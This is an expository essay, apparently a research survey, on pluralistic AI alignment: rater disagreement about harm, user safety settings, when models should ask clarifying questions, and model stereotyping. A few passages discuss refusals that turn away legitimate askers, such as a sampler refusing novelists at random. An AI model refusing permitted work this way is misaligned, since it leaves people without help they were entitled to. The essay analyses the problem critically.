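If 70% of people give one safe answer, 25% give another and 5% give a dangerous one, excluding the dangerous answer changes the shares of the safe ones to 70/95 and 25/95, or about 74% and 26%.

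Of all the policies that stay inside the window, this one departs least from the population. A common measure of departure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For any policy $q$ inside the window,

$$\sum_{i \in W} q_i \ln\frac{q_i}{p_i} = \sum_{i \in W} q_i \ln\frac{q_i}{r_i} - \ln \sum_{j \in W} p_j$$

The final term, including its minus sign, adds the same amount for every policy (0.05 in the example). The sum before it can't be negative, by the proof given for cross-entropy, and is zero only when $q$ equals $r$.

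Even so, the rescaled shares may not match what the population would say if the dangerous answer were unavailable. Rescaling treats the 5% who gave that answer as if they would split 74 to 26 like everyone else. If they would all choose the second answer instead, the right shares would be 70% and 30%.

The filter also has to recognize the dangerous answer however it is worded. A filter that catches 99% of the bleach replies lowers the risk of at least one getting through in 1,000 conversations from 63% to 1%, but a million conversations would still produce about ten bleach replies. Top-p sampling can't replace the filter because it removes answers for being rare, so it can drop a harmless remedy that 2% of people use and keep a dangerous one that 30% believe in.

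### Who draws the window

Sorensen and colleagues list several ways to set the limits. A developer could ask experts, impose top-down restrictions, or poll people about which answers are reasonable and require a minimum level of support. Such a minimum has the same weakness as top-p, because an answer's popularity is a poor guide to how dangerous it is.

Experts know more about the danger, but they sometimes disagree too. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026), three experts scored 360 responses from a chatbot. On whether the responses kept appropriate boundaries, one expert gave 332 of them a 2. Another gave 170 of them a 4, including 163 that the first expert had given a 2. The stricter expert was consistent and seemed to be applying a different clinical standard, so adding more raters of both kinds wouldn't resolve the disagreement, and someone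 would have to choose a standard.

Another option is to restrict a reply only if it would harm other people. *SHARD* (2026), a training method that aims at both safety and helpfulness, draws on John Stuart Mill's principle that only harm to others justifies interference. Under its guidelines, moral disapproval and speculative risks do not justify restricting a reply. Where harm to a third party is unclear, the model should lean toward helping, and it should clarify or redirect in preference to refusing. This lets an adult get frank information about a risky hobby. It shouldn't allow the bleach answer, even though the person hurt is the asker, because the asker wanted to clean a bathroom and never agreed to the risk. A test based on harm to others therefore needs a separate requirement that the reply be true.

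The range of acceptable answers depends partly on where the asker lives. For *Pluralis v0.1*, Parrish, Shinde and colleagues (2026) had regional teams write 6,448 prompts for six Asian countries and territories, each pairing a short question with a picture. One question is about packing an e-cigarette, which is unremarkable in most places but illegal in Singapore, Taiwan and India. Another is about giving someone a clock. In Chinese, "giving a clock" sounds almost the same as attending a funeral, so the gift is deeply tactless, though harmless. Parrish and colleagues score safety and cultural appropriateness separately for this reason. Once the model knows the country, there is little to disagree about in either question.

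### How much people disagree about harm

Knowing the country resolves far less disagreement when raters judge whether a chatbot's reply is offensive, biased or harmful. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) measured this disagreement in *DICES Dataset*. They had 104 US raters of different ages, genders and ethnicities judge each of 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something undesirable. Just over 60% of the ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". The majority of raters disagreed with a safety expert on 34% of the conversations. On 30% of all conversations, the expert was stricter, judging unsafe what the majority judged safe.

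Some of the disagreement may come from the broad definition of "unsafe." A single "yes" to any of 16 questions was enough for that label, and the questions covered promoting a brand and engaging with a controversial political topic as well as serious harm.

Newer studies find as much disagreement but differ on which raters are stricter. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, asked 637 people from 30 demographic groups about 1,000 images and the prompts that produced them. Agreement was 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but the researchers had favored images that divided earlier raters. This time the trained raters were often more lenient. Like two automatic safety classifiers, they missed many images that the diverse raters found harmful, especially images showing bias. An expert panel can therefore be too strict for the public on one kind of content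 and too lenient on another.

Group membership explains little of this disagreement. Rastogi and colleagues found that a Black rater would see greater personal harm than a white rater with a probability of only 0.57, where 0.5 would mean no difference. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, found that a rater's cultural region helps to predict safety ratings in six datasets, even after accounting for age, gender and ethnicity, but on average it accounted for only about 5% of the differences between raters. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) likewise finds only a weak demographic signal in the DICES ratings.

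For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 Americans rate the harmfulness of the same 150 requests from 0 to 100. They disagreed most about requests of middling to high harm. Features of the requests, such as whether they involved children or crime, explained 27% of the variation in ratings. The raters' demographic and psychological traits explained 2%, or 7% when the researchers allowed traits to interact.

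A developer who ignores culture because its average effect is small would miss some unsafe items. Saakyan and colleagues estimate that raters from too few cultures would wrongly mark about 10% of items as safe.

### In the reply, in the rule or in the settings

When people disagree about whether a request is harmful, a model can reflect that disagreement in its individual replies, in one rule for everybody, or in settings that each user controls. For example, 70% of people might find a request for a graphic battle scene acceptable, while 30% find it harmful.

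A sampler would write the scene for 700 of 1,000 askers and refuse the other 300. It would turn away novelists at random and still show the scene to most of the people who object to it. If the harm fell on someone outside the conversation, as with a defamatory story about a neighbor, refusing three requests in ten would hardly protect the neighbor, so it wouldn't satisfy people who want less harm.

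A single rule avoids the arbitrariness, but its effect depends on how the developer combines the ratings. Suppose a reply demeans a group that makes up 10% of the population. If 80% of that group and 20% of everyone else object, that is 26% of the population, so a majority vote would pass the reply. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) warns that majority voting can mismeasure harm to the people most exposed to it in this way.

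The developer could lower the number of objections needed to restrict a reply. But safety evaluations often use only three to five raters per item, and some raters will object to a harmless reply by mistake. If each does so 10% of the time, five raters drawn at random from the population give these results:

| Objections needed, out of five | Demeaning reply restricted | Harmless reply restricted |
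|---|---|---|
| 3 (majority) | 11% | 1% |
| 2 | 39% | 8% |
| 1 | 78% | 41% |

Choosing different raters works better than lowering the threshold. If all five raters come from the group that the reply demeans, a majority vote restricts the reply 94% of the time and restricts only 1% of harmless replies. This requires knowing who is exposed to the harm, which is easier for an insult than for a vague risk to society. It also suits harms that consist largely in how a reply affects the people who read it, but no group of raters can establish by vote whether a drug dose is dangerous.

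Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, tested ways of combining ratings in training. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate replies on gender-related topics. Raters gave the same reply different scores in about 85% of cases, though a difference of one point on a five-point scale was enough to count. The researchers then trained seven models of different kinds to be less toxic, handling the disagreement in five ways:

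| Ratings used in training | Reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| All of them | 0.242 |
| The average for each reply | 0.229 |
| The majority rating | 0.158 |
| One rater's rating | 0.146 |
| Only replies on which all raters agreed | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating cut toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. Averaging did almost as well, so the benefit seems to come from preserving how strongly people felt, which a majority vote discards. Keeping only replies with unanimous ratings probably did badly because there were so few of them. These results don't support sampling when the model replies, because Ali and colleagues tested the models at temperature 0, so the raters' disagreement shaped a single pattern of behavior. Using one rater per reply, the method most like sampling, was also among the weaker ones.

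User settings suit judgments that vary from person to person. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 predicted a person's ratings of new requests more accurately from 100 of that person's own ratings than from the average ratings of all participants. Its average error was about 20 points out of 100 with the person's own ratings and about 25 with the averages. *MOSAIC* (2026) describes an existing method, CoSA, that lets users specify safety requirements, which the model then follows without retraining.

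A setting can waive protection only for the person who chooses it. The novelist can turn on graphic violence, but no setting should allow the defamatory story, because the neighbor hasn't agreed to it. Sorensen and colleagues also envision customization within guardrails. The default still matters because many people never open the settings, and a developer has to choose that default by one of the rules above.

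Bao and colleagues apply these methods in order. Hard limits on safety, law and privacy come first, and no other benefit justifies crossing them. If the facts or the user's intent remain unclear, the model asks, declines or refers the matter to someone else. Only if legitimate parties still have a stable disagreement does the model present several positions, adapt to the user's context or let the people affected decide.

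### What may vary in advice on chronic pain

Dhingra uses the question "How should I manage my severe chronic pain?" to show that one reply can need both uniformity and variety. The reply must be factually correct, so what it says about drug interactions should not vary. It must be safe, so it should never suggest a dangerous dose. It must also be useful, so it should offer a range of treatments, such as medicines and therapy.

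An overdose of paracetamol, also called acetaminophen, can destroy the liver. The usual maximum for adults is 4 grams a day. If 3% of people think that doubling it is fine when the pain is bad enough, 30 of every 1,000 patients who use a population sampler will get dangerous advice. As with the shape of the Earth, a window that removes the wrong answer leaves only one answer, so there is nothing to sample.

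Several treatments can be reasonable for the same patient. One person may refuse opioids after seeing a relative become addicted, while another can't get to weekly physiotherapy. A single reply should still list the options, because a sampled recommendation would hide all but one.

A model should give the same dosage limit from one run to the next, but the limit should depend on the patient. A safe dose for a healthy adult can be too much for someone with liver disease, so the model may need to ask about health conditions before it gives a number. Dhingra notes that leaving out attributes such as age and race can avoid stereotypes but also make diagnosis less accurate. Uniform training has drawbacks too. Dhingra cites work by Mire and colleagues (2025) showing that the reward models used in safety training penalize African American English. A patient's dialect shouldn't change the dosage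 limit, and the model shouldn't treat it as a danger sign.

### Plural answers to health questions

*VITAL* (Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models handle such variety in health. The benchmark contains 5,400 multiple-choice questions and 13,100 situations that involve conflicting values. For the situation "Abstain from vaccination", the listed values are health, autonomy and the duty to protect others. Other items are about what a parent should do when an overweight 12-year-old refuses to diet, or whether it is right to grow human organs in animals.

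People often disagree on these questions. *Demographic Pluralism* reports that in 41.8% of VITAL's question–country pairs, no more than 60% of respondents chose any one answer. That share is somewhat lower than in the general survey collection it also used.

Shetty and colleagues tested eight models from 2024 or earlier. To measure Overton pluralism, they had another model check what share of the listed values each reply covered. The best result was 40.6%, from Google's small Gemma model with an instruction to be pluralistic. A more elaborate method, Modular Pluralism, has several smaller models comment from different perspectives and the main model summarize their comments. With Gemma it covered 22.2%, less than the 38.6% that Gemma covered with no special instruction. Part of the gap is an artifact of checking replies sentence by sentence, which favored longer ones. But human judges also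 tended to prefer the replies written with a simple instruction.

Base models generally matched the distribution of survey answers better than their post-trained versions, whose probabilities were more concentrated. Gemma's entropy, a measure of spread that is zero when a model is certain, fell from 1.54 to 0.33 after post-training. A patient asking about vaccines needs the concentrated answer to be right.

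None of VITAL's scores measures that. One of its situations is "donating a kidney when i have only one". Shetty and colleagues credit a reply with wider coverage for discussing selflessness, access to healthcare and religious taboos. But a person seriously considering this most needs to know that they would have no kidney left and would need dialysis or a transplant to survive. A reply could mention every listed value and not state that fact until the fourth paragraph. A health benchmark should check that the reply describes the danger correctly before it awards points for perspectives.

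### Does work on pluralism neglect safety?

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in the talk *Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment*, says that in papers on pluralism "there is not much concern about safety questions". The papers are mostly about how to bring more people's perspectives into a model. Kasirzadeh also finds that many of them have no theory of pluralism, and warns of "pluralistic washing", in which developers add some general perspectives without facing harder questions about democracy. Developers have to decide which values count, whose views represent them, how to measure those views and how to resolve conflicts. They also need to justify these decisions, but Kasirzadeh thinks they usually leave the justification implicit.

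In March 2026, *MOSAIC* similarly criticized the "limited attention" to when models should refuse under different safety requirements. This criticism was never true of the whole field, since DICES appeared in 2023 and Sorensen and colleagues allowed for safety restrictions in their definition of a reasonable answer. It is less true now that Li, Parrish, Saakyan and their colleagues have all studied disagreement about harm directly.

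Ali and colleagues go further and argue that no conflict is necessary, because in their experiments "inclusive approaches enhance safety outcomes". Their evidence is good for toxicity, where more people's reactions give a fuller measure of the harm. It doesn't extend to the bleach or painkiller examples, where including more opinions only adds mistaken ones.

Rater studies can show that a threshold of two objections protects a minority better than a threshold of three, but they can't show who has the right to choose the threshold, and that question is still largely open. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) describes a way to involve more of the public in drawing up policies for AI, by having AI agents represent diverse human perspectives. In a simplified version with 746 participants, people preferred this to a process run by a single AI. That preference does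 little to establish legitimacy, and the paper recommends using such agents to extend people's participation, not to replace it.

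## Asking a clarifying question

If a model needs to know about a patient's liver to name a safe dose, it can ask. The patient needs a few seconds to reply, and the reply might prevent an overdose. Most questions do less good, and a chatbot that asked about everything it didn't know would be exhausting. Under decision theory, a model should ask if the expected improvement in its final answer outweighs the burden of asking.

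### What a question is worth

Suppose a product's minimum purchase age is 18 where 60% of askers live and 21 where the other 40% live. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, a model that doesn't ask where the person lives does best by saying "18", which scores 0.6 on average. A model that asks and gets a reply always scores 1. The value of information is the difference, 0.4, so asking is worthwhile if the inconvenience to the user is less than 40% of the value of a right answer.

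If a wrong answer loses 10 points, saying "18" has an expected score of $0.6 \times 1 - 0.4 \times 10 = -3.4$. Asking raises this to 1, so it is worthwhile if the penalty for asking is less than 4.4 points. In general, if the most common answer is right with probability $p$ and a wrong answer loses $L$ points, the value of information is $(1-p)(1+L)$.

High stakes make a question very valuable only when the model has no safe alternative. The figure of 4.4 applies when a model that doesn't ask has to guess. If it can decline to name an age, which scores 0, a question adds at most 1. A cautious answer can also reduce the value of asking. If wrongly telling a 19-year-old to go ahead scores −10, but needlessly telling one to wait scores 0, then answering "21" is worth 0.4 and a question adds 0.6.

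For any question $q$, with $x$ the request, $c$ the unknown context, $a$ the user's reply and $U(y,c)$ the worth of answer $y$ in context $c$,

$$\text{VoI}(q) = \sum_a P(a \mid x, q)\,\max_y \mathbb{E}[U(y,c) \mid x, q, a] \;-\; \max_y \mathbb{E}[U(y,c) \mid x]$$

Pranav, Cherep and colleagues (2026) value questions this way in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*. A question's value can't be negative, because the model could always ignore the reply and answer as it would have without asking.

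The value of asking a question can be zero even if the model is very uncertain. If a 30-year-old can legally buy a product in both of the places they might live, asking where they live is pointless, although the reply would remove almost a full bit of uncertainty. A question is useful only if the reply could change the answer, which often depends on the user's purpose. Pranav and colleagues give the example of a request for a picture of a family having breakfast. The model could ask what the family is eating or what wood the table is made of. If the picture is for a furniture catalog, the question about the table is probably more useful.

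Some users leave instead of answering a clarifying question. If one in five leaves without an answer, asking for clarification about the minimum age is worth 0.8 instead of 1, and its advantage over saying "18" falls from 0.4 to 0.2. If more than two in five leave, asking is worse than guessing, even if the question doesn't inconvenience the users who stay.

### Stating the answer for each case

A model can often get the benefit of a question without asking it. If the product's minimum age is 18 in one province and 21 in the next, a single sentence can state both rules and let the reader pick. Such a conditional answer is right for everybody:

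| Policy | Average worth if a wrong answer costs nothing | Average worth if a wrong answer costs 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Sample "18" and "21" in a 60 to 40 ratio | 0.52 | −4.28 |
| Always "18" | 0.60 | −3.40 |
| Decline to answer | 0 | 0 |
| Ask, then answer | 1 minus the cost of asking | 1 minus the cost of asking |
| State both rules | 1 minus the cost of reading | 1 minus the cost of reading |

Whether to ask or to state every rule depends on the penalties in the last two rows. If the penalty is 0.01 for each additional rule the user has to read and 0.1 for a question, the conditional answer is better for up to ten rules. The number of rules matters more than the number of places, because fifty states with only two rules among them may need just one sentence and a short list of exceptions.

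Asking is better than giving a conditional answer when people can't tell which case is theirs. Someone hurt in a car accident knows where it happened and where both drivers live, but probably doesn't know which state's law governs the damages. The model can ask for those facts and work out which law applies. But a conditional answer lets people keep facts to themselves. A patient can read that people with liver disease should check with a doctor before taking the usual dose, without telling a company whether they have it.

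OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide* suggests that developers tell the model to respond to an ambiguous request either with one to three precise questions or with two or three plausible interpretations and the assumptions behind them. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) gives an example that combines the two. A user asks whether it is better to adopt a dog or buy one from a breeder. The approved reply suggests adoption for people who want to give a dog in need a home, and a breeder for people with specific needs, such as a hypoallergenic dog. It then asks whether the user wants more information on either. The user gets a useful answer right away and can ignore the question.

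### Simulating the reply before asking

The formula requires probabilities for every possible reply, and nobody can list all the things a user might mean. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to estimate the formula's quantities. Its procedure, REVOIR, runs before each reply and requires no training.

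The model first writes several hypotheses about what the user wants (five in the question-answering tests). It weights each by how well it fits the conversation so far, and revises the list and the weights as new messages arrive. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues have the model write out the weights because token probabilities can change with irrelevant features such as typos and length.

Next, the model works out the value of answering now by drafting an answer, scoring it against each hypothesis, and taking the weighted average of the scores.

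The model then drafts several questions. To evaluate each one, it samples a hypothesis about the user's intent according to the weights and writes the reply a user with that intent would give. It updates its weights as if the reply were real and estimates how good its answer would then be. It averages these estimates over simulated replies, then subtracts the burden on the user of reading the question and writing a reply. If the best question has a higher expected value than answering now, the model asks it.

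For the minimum age, the two hypotheses have weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and the draft answer "18" scores 0.6. A simulated reply to "Where do you live?" rules out one hypothesis, so the answer that follows scores 1. If asking carries a penalty of 0.1, the question scores 0.9 and the model asks it. "Is it a present?" would not change the weights and would score 0.5, so the model would answer instead of asking that.

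### Answer first, correct later

Users can also correct a model that has guessed wrong, an option that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues say earlier work on clarification neglected. REVOIR includes it by simulating the user's reaction to an answer as well as to a question:

$$V_{\text{act}} = R_{\text{now}} + \mathbb{E}[\,R_{\text{after correction}} - C_{\text{correction}}\,]$$

Here $R_{\text{now}}$ is the value of the immediate answer, and the rest is the expected value of trying again after a correction, minus the effort of making the correction. Nothing is added if the user accepts the answer.

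Suppose having to correct the model about the minimum age reduces the value to the user by 0.1, the same as having to answer a question. Saying "18" immediately is then worth $0.6 + 0.4 \times (1 - 0.1) = 0.96$, while asking is worth 0.90. Guessing is better because only 40% of users have to correct the model, whereas all of them would have to answer its question.

The advantage of answering first depends on users noticing when the answer is wrong. If only half of those who get the wrong age notice, answering first is worth 0.78, and asking is better. People who ask for a minimum age don't know it, so a bare "18" gives them no reason to object. If the reply names the place it assumes, they can see at once whether it's the wrong one.

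The mistake also has to be reversible. An agent that deletes the wrong files may not be able to recover them. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a principle, added to the Model Spec in September 2025, that agents should minimize irreversible actions and prefer reversible approaches. An agent that works this way can act first more often and save its questions for steps it can't undo.

### How well REVOIR works

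Nguyen-Hien and colleagues first tested REVOIR on CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 ambiguous questions, each with its possible meanings and the right answer for each meaning. One language model played the user and another graded the answers. Human judgments agreed with the simulated user on 72 of 89 decisions about whether to accept an answer, and with the grader on 41 of 57 comparisons.

Models that simply reasoned about whether to ask or answer seldom asked anything, and they gave fewer correct answers than REVOIR. Giving them more time to reason didn't help much. They still asked very few questions, apparently because they spent the extra effort composing an answer. A variant of REVOIR that chose questions by how much uncertainty they would remove was about as accurate as the original, but with GPT-5.4-mini, uncertainty-based methods needed 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

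In a comparison using a small Llama model, REVOIR asked fewer questions when the simulated users could correct answers, and the total number of questions and corrections also fell. Every other method ended up with more of both.

The household test, ADAPT, is a text simulation with more than 230 objects. An agent prepares a meal, such as an omelet, for a user with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. The score is the share of these preferences that the finished meal satisfies. REVOIR reached 58.8% for user types it had seen examples of and 56.0% for new types. A model fine-tuned to ask good questions reached 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. An agent that always asked scored about six points below REVOIR.

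Nguyen-Hien and colleagues set the penalty for bothering the user with a question close to zero in this test, so that penalty can't explain why REVOIR asked so few. It seems most of the possible questions would have done little to improve the meal. Even so, more than 40% of preferences went unmet, and all the users were simulated.

REVOIR also looks only one question ahead, so it can miss questions that are useful only together. Suppose that only permit holders with electric cars may use Main Street, that 30% of drivers have permits and that, independently, 40% have electric cars. If a driver asks whether they may use the street, the best guess is "no", which is right for 88% of drivers. "No" is still the best guess if the model learns only that the driver has a permit, or only that the car is electric. Each question therefore looks worthless on its own, although asking both would make every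 answer right.

### How often models ask

Most models hardly ever ask clarifying questions, whether the topic is legal or not. On legal questions, they also rarely mention that decisive facts are missing. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) examined 5,000 real queries to a commercial assistant and found that over half lacked critical information. They built a test called VagueBench to measure how models handle such queries.

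Zhang and colleagues began with more than 100,000 queries from users who had agreed to share them and kept 4,930 that were complete. Language models listed each query's goals and details, and the researchers then removed some of these in stages. For example, from a request to summarize an article in five bullet points about its economic implications, they first removed the word "summarize", which made the goal unclear. A vaguer version read only "Help me work on this article". Because the researchers know what they removed, they can count how much of it a model recovers. A simulated user has the full request but reveals a missing item only if the model asks about it.

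The test covered seven models and 250 requests, each written in one complete and two vague versions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 asked a question on 8.8% of requests with an unclear goal and on 8.4% of the vaguest ones. GPT-5.4 asked on 1.6% and 10.8%, respectively. None of the four open models asked on more than 3.6%. OpenAI had introduced GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT as a model that delivers what users ask for "with less back and forth", so the companies may see asking few questions as a selling point.

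These rates make the models look somewhat worse than they are, because VagueBench treats asking as the right response to every vague request. A model that answers "recommend a laptop" with one suggestion for each of three budgets has handled the missing detail sensibly, but is still marked as failing to ask. For a request to "work on" an article, it is harder to think of a good reply that isn't a question.

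Zhang and colleagues suspect that post-training has taught models to answer immediately, since larger models asked no more reliably than small ones. Their experiments with Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, support this explanation:

| Version of Qwen3.5-27B | Asks when the goal is unclear | Asks when the request is vaguest | Asks when the request is complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.6% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
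| Instructed to ask | 38.4% | 47.2% | 42.8% |
| Trained to imitate the best dialogues | 82.0% | 85.6% | 6.4% |
| Trained by comparing questions | 88.4% | 91.2% | 5.2% |

When instructed to ask clarifying questions, the model did so, but about as often when no information was missing as when some was. It learned when a question was needed only through training.

To train the version in the bottom row, a stronger model proposed several questions at each point in a dialogue, and the simulated user answered them. Zhang and colleagues rewarded each question for the missing items it uncovered and for the completeness of the answers in dialogues that continued from it. Training then favored questions that scored better than the others proposed at the same point. Counting the later answers is one way to avoid REVOIR's short horizon. Without that part of the reward, the final answer's score for completeness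 and accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.06 to 0.07.

On the vaguest requests, the trained model scored 0.67 on this measure, compared with 0.38 before training and 0.53 for the much more capable GPT-5.4. The increase in clarifying questions carried over only partly to other tests. On a separate set of ambiguous questions, the trained Qwen model asked for clarification 16.3% of the time, up from 1.1%. Zhang and colleagues expect smaller gains with real people, who give partial answers and change the subject. They also warn that a developer could use the same training to make a model collect more personal information than it needs.

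### How much questions recover

A model that asks more often may still ask about the wrong things. Pranav and colleagues measured how much this matters by having an assistant write prompts for an image generator. They split very detailed descriptions of photographs into facts and hid between one and 15 facts from each. The assistant, a small Qwen model, saw a short request based on the remaining facts. It could question a simulated user who had the complete description, and then had to write its own description.

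When the assistant asked no questions, its version contained 14.8% of the hidden facts, which it must have guessed. Allowing it one question per hidden fact raised this only to 27.7%. After training that rewarded it for each fact recovered, it reached 78.2% with the same number of questions. Without questions, the trained assistant recovered only 13.6%, so the gain came from what it asked rather than from better guessing.

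The trained assistants usually stopped too early when Pranav and colleagues let them decide how many questions to ask, and recovery fell by 7 to 13 percentage points.

Pranav and colleagues then tested the assistant with 76 people, which neither REVOIR nor VagueBench had done for their question-asking models. Participants looked at a photograph, wrote a prompt for it and answered up to 15 questions, stopping whenever they liked. They answered an average of 2.81 questions from the trained assistant and 4.90 from the untrained one, and the trained assistant's images ended up closer to the photographs. The similarity between image and photograph, where 1 is identical, rose by 0.016 during a conversation with the trained assistant and by 0.0085 with the untrained one. Both gains are small, perhaps because the participants' prompts were already long, with a median of 74 words.

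Counting only questions understates the effort involved. The trained assistant asked longer questions and got longer replies, so the average conversation grew from 195 to 267 words, although it took less time, about seven and a half minutes instead of nine. A developer trying to limit the burden on users should therefore count words or minutes as well as questions. REVOIR, for example, bases its costs on words.

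### The rule in OpenAI's Model Spec

Since at least February 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec has told models to "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate". Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists this rule as a guideline, the document's lowest level of authority, so developers and users can override it. The October 2025 version also tells models to consider their assumptions about what a user intends and ask where appropriate. OpenAI's summary of its August 2026 changes doesn't mention the rule, so that update probably left it in place.

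"When appropriate" leaves the model with the hard part, which is deciding when to ask. A sensible way to decide is to compare how much a question is expected to improve the answer with the burden of asking it. The instruction to state assumptions matters just as much, because it lets users catch a wrong guess, which makes it safer to answer without asking first.

A written rule doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's models of the time with 20 prompts for each of 46 statements in the Model Spec. The models complied in about 76% of cases, as judged by OpenAI's own models. GPT-5.4's results on VagueBench suggest that asking clarifying questions was still uncommon a year later, though a model that stated its assumptions and answered would have followed at least half of the rule.

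### What asking can't resolve

A question helps if the user knows something the model needs. On a matter of opinion, the obvious question is what the user thinks, and it appears worth asking under the formula. Suppose a reply about car-free streets succeeds if it matches the resident's existing view. Recommending broad expansion succeeds half the time. A model that asks "What do you think?" and then agrees succeeds every time, so the question is worth 0.5, more than asking for the location was worth in the minimum-age example.

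But the resident would then just be reading the opinion they had typed. Agreement with the asker is a plausible sign of a useful answer when the model has to guess their opinion, but not when it can ask for that opinion and repeat it. If the aim is to help residents think the question through, their current opinion does little to show what the city should do. Residents who haven't made up their minds need the most help, and they can't answer the clarifying question.

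Other questions do give the model useful information. Whether a resident relies on a car affects which arguments apply, and whether they want a recommendation or the case for each side determines what kind of reply would be useful. Even a question about values can help if it doesn't ask for the conclusion itself. A resident who says that quiet matters more to them than quick journeys has given the model a premise to reason from, and may not have worked out what it implies for car-free streets.

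The Model Spec's example about affirmative action shows two acceptable ways to ask. In one reply, the model offers to present different perspectives and asks why the user wants to know. In the other, it summarizes the arguments on both sides before asking for the user's view, so the answer can't influence the summary.

Asking also fails when the user doesn't have the missing information. A tenant can't tell the model how a court will rule on an unclear statute. A user's belief that the Earth is flat affects where the model should begin its explanation, but not what it should conclude. The participants in Pranav and colleagues' study could look at the photograph they wanted to match. Someone planning a new kitchen, though, may not know what they like until they see it, so a few rough sketches might help them more than a long list of questions.

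Sometimes a user knows that a question is contested and insists that the model pick a side anyway. The Model Spec approves a reply in which the model says it is flipping an imaginary coin and gives the result. This answers a question of opinion at random, but unlike a population sampler, the model tells the user that chance decided the answer.

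## Inferring the context from what the model already knows

Instead of asking the user for missing context, a model can guess it from evidence it already has, which takes no effort from the user. This evidence includes the language the user writes in and what they have said so far. Some chatbots also store memories of earlier conversations or receive the user's rough location, and the operator (the business that runs the service) may have written instructions describing its customers.

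### Updating on a signal

Return to the product whose minimum age is 18 where 60% of askers live and 21 where the other 40% live. Suppose that 90% of askers in the first place write in a particular language, compared with 20% in the second. Under Bayes' rule, seeing that language multiplies the odds of the first place by the ratio of these two rates:

$$\frac{P(\text{first place} \mid \text{language})}{P(\text{second place} \mid \text{language})} = \frac{0.6}{0.4} \times \frac{0.9}{0.2} = 6.75$$

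Odds of 6.75 to 1 correspond to a probability of about 87%. If a right answer is worth 1, the value of asking where the person lives therefore falls from 0.4 to 0.13.

Writing in another language is also evidence of where the asker lives. Only 16% of the askers who do so live in the first location, so the model should tell them "21". A model that follows both rules is right for 86% of all askers, compared with 60% for a model that ignores language.

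A second signal of the same strength would raise the 87% to 97%, but only if it is independent of the first among people in the same place. A phone's language setting is not independent of the language of the message, so a model that treats it as independent evidence will overestimate the probability.

Signals about a user's location can also be wrong for different reasons. A stored memory may date from before the user moved, an earlier message may have been about a cousin abroad, and a user who writes in Chinese may live in Canada. Operator instructions are often the best evidence of location, since a shop that delivers within one state knows which law covers its customers.

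Earlier messages can show which date a user means, as well as which place. Dhingra gives the example "Who was the President of the United States in 2025?" The answer is Joe Biden until January 20 and Donald Trump after that. Without other evidence, "Trump" is the better guess, because it is right for about 95% of the year. If the user just asked about a law signed in the first week of January, they probably mean Biden.

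### Facts about the asker and groups they belong to

In these examples, one fact determines the answer. On a matter of opinion, knowing which group someone belongs to only narrows the spread of answers, because members of the group still disagree.

Statisticians measure this narrowing by the share of the variation in answers that group membership explains. If a share $p$ of people choose one of two options, the variance of their answers is $p(1-p)$. Wu and Bodhwani give an example of two equal groups, where 80% of one and 20% of the other prefer option A. The variance is 0.25 for everyone together and 0.16 within each group, so membership explains the remaining 0.09, or 36% of the total.

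Real groups often explain much less. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, calculated from a large US survey that people's political views explain about 10% of the variation in attitudes to gender roles and 1.5% of the variation in confidence in banks. The table converts these figures to the simplest case, with two equal groups and opinion evenly divided overall:

| What the model knows | Variation explained | "Yes" in each group | Best guess is right |
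|---|---|---|---|
| A fact that settles the answer | 100% | 100% and 0% | 100% |
| The group in Wu and Bodhwani's example | 36% | 80% and 20% | 80% |
| Politics, for attitudes to gender roles | 10% | 66% and 34% | 66% |
| Politics, for confidence in banks | 1.5% | 56% and 44% | 56% |

Combining several traits can narrow the spread further, but each finer group contains fewer survey respondents, as Wu and Bodhwani note, so the estimates become less reliable.

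What a person has already said is usually better evidence than their demographics. In *Necessary for What?*, Wang, Shan and Ku (2026) gave models eight of a survey respondent's answers and had them predict others. Adding 15 demographic details, such as the respondent's age, education and ethnicity, barely improved the predictions of individual answers.

### Stereotyping and flattening

A group label reveals so little that a model should adjust its guess only slightly when given one. Chen and colleagues found that models adjust far too much. They gave four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, the traits of real survey respondents and had them answer as those people. In the models' answers, politics explained 60 to 69% of the variation in attitudes to gender roles and up to 67% of the variation in confidence in banks. In the two-group case, 67% would mean that 91% of one group and 9% of the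 other trust the banks, whereas the real figures would be 56% and 44%.

These caricatures also predict individuals badly. Chen and colleagues built a lookup table that returns the most common answer among people with similar traits. On questions about values from 63 countries, models that gave a single answer were 14 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the table. The larger models stereotyped at least as strongly as the smallest one.

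Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, measured the pull toward the group directly. They gave seven models the profiles of 1,000 people from the World Values Survey and counted how often a model's answers were closer to the typical answers of the person's group than the person's own answers were. The answers of another group member picked at random would be closer about half the time. Qwen2.5-72B's answers were closer for 83% of people, and GPT-5.1's were closer for 81%.

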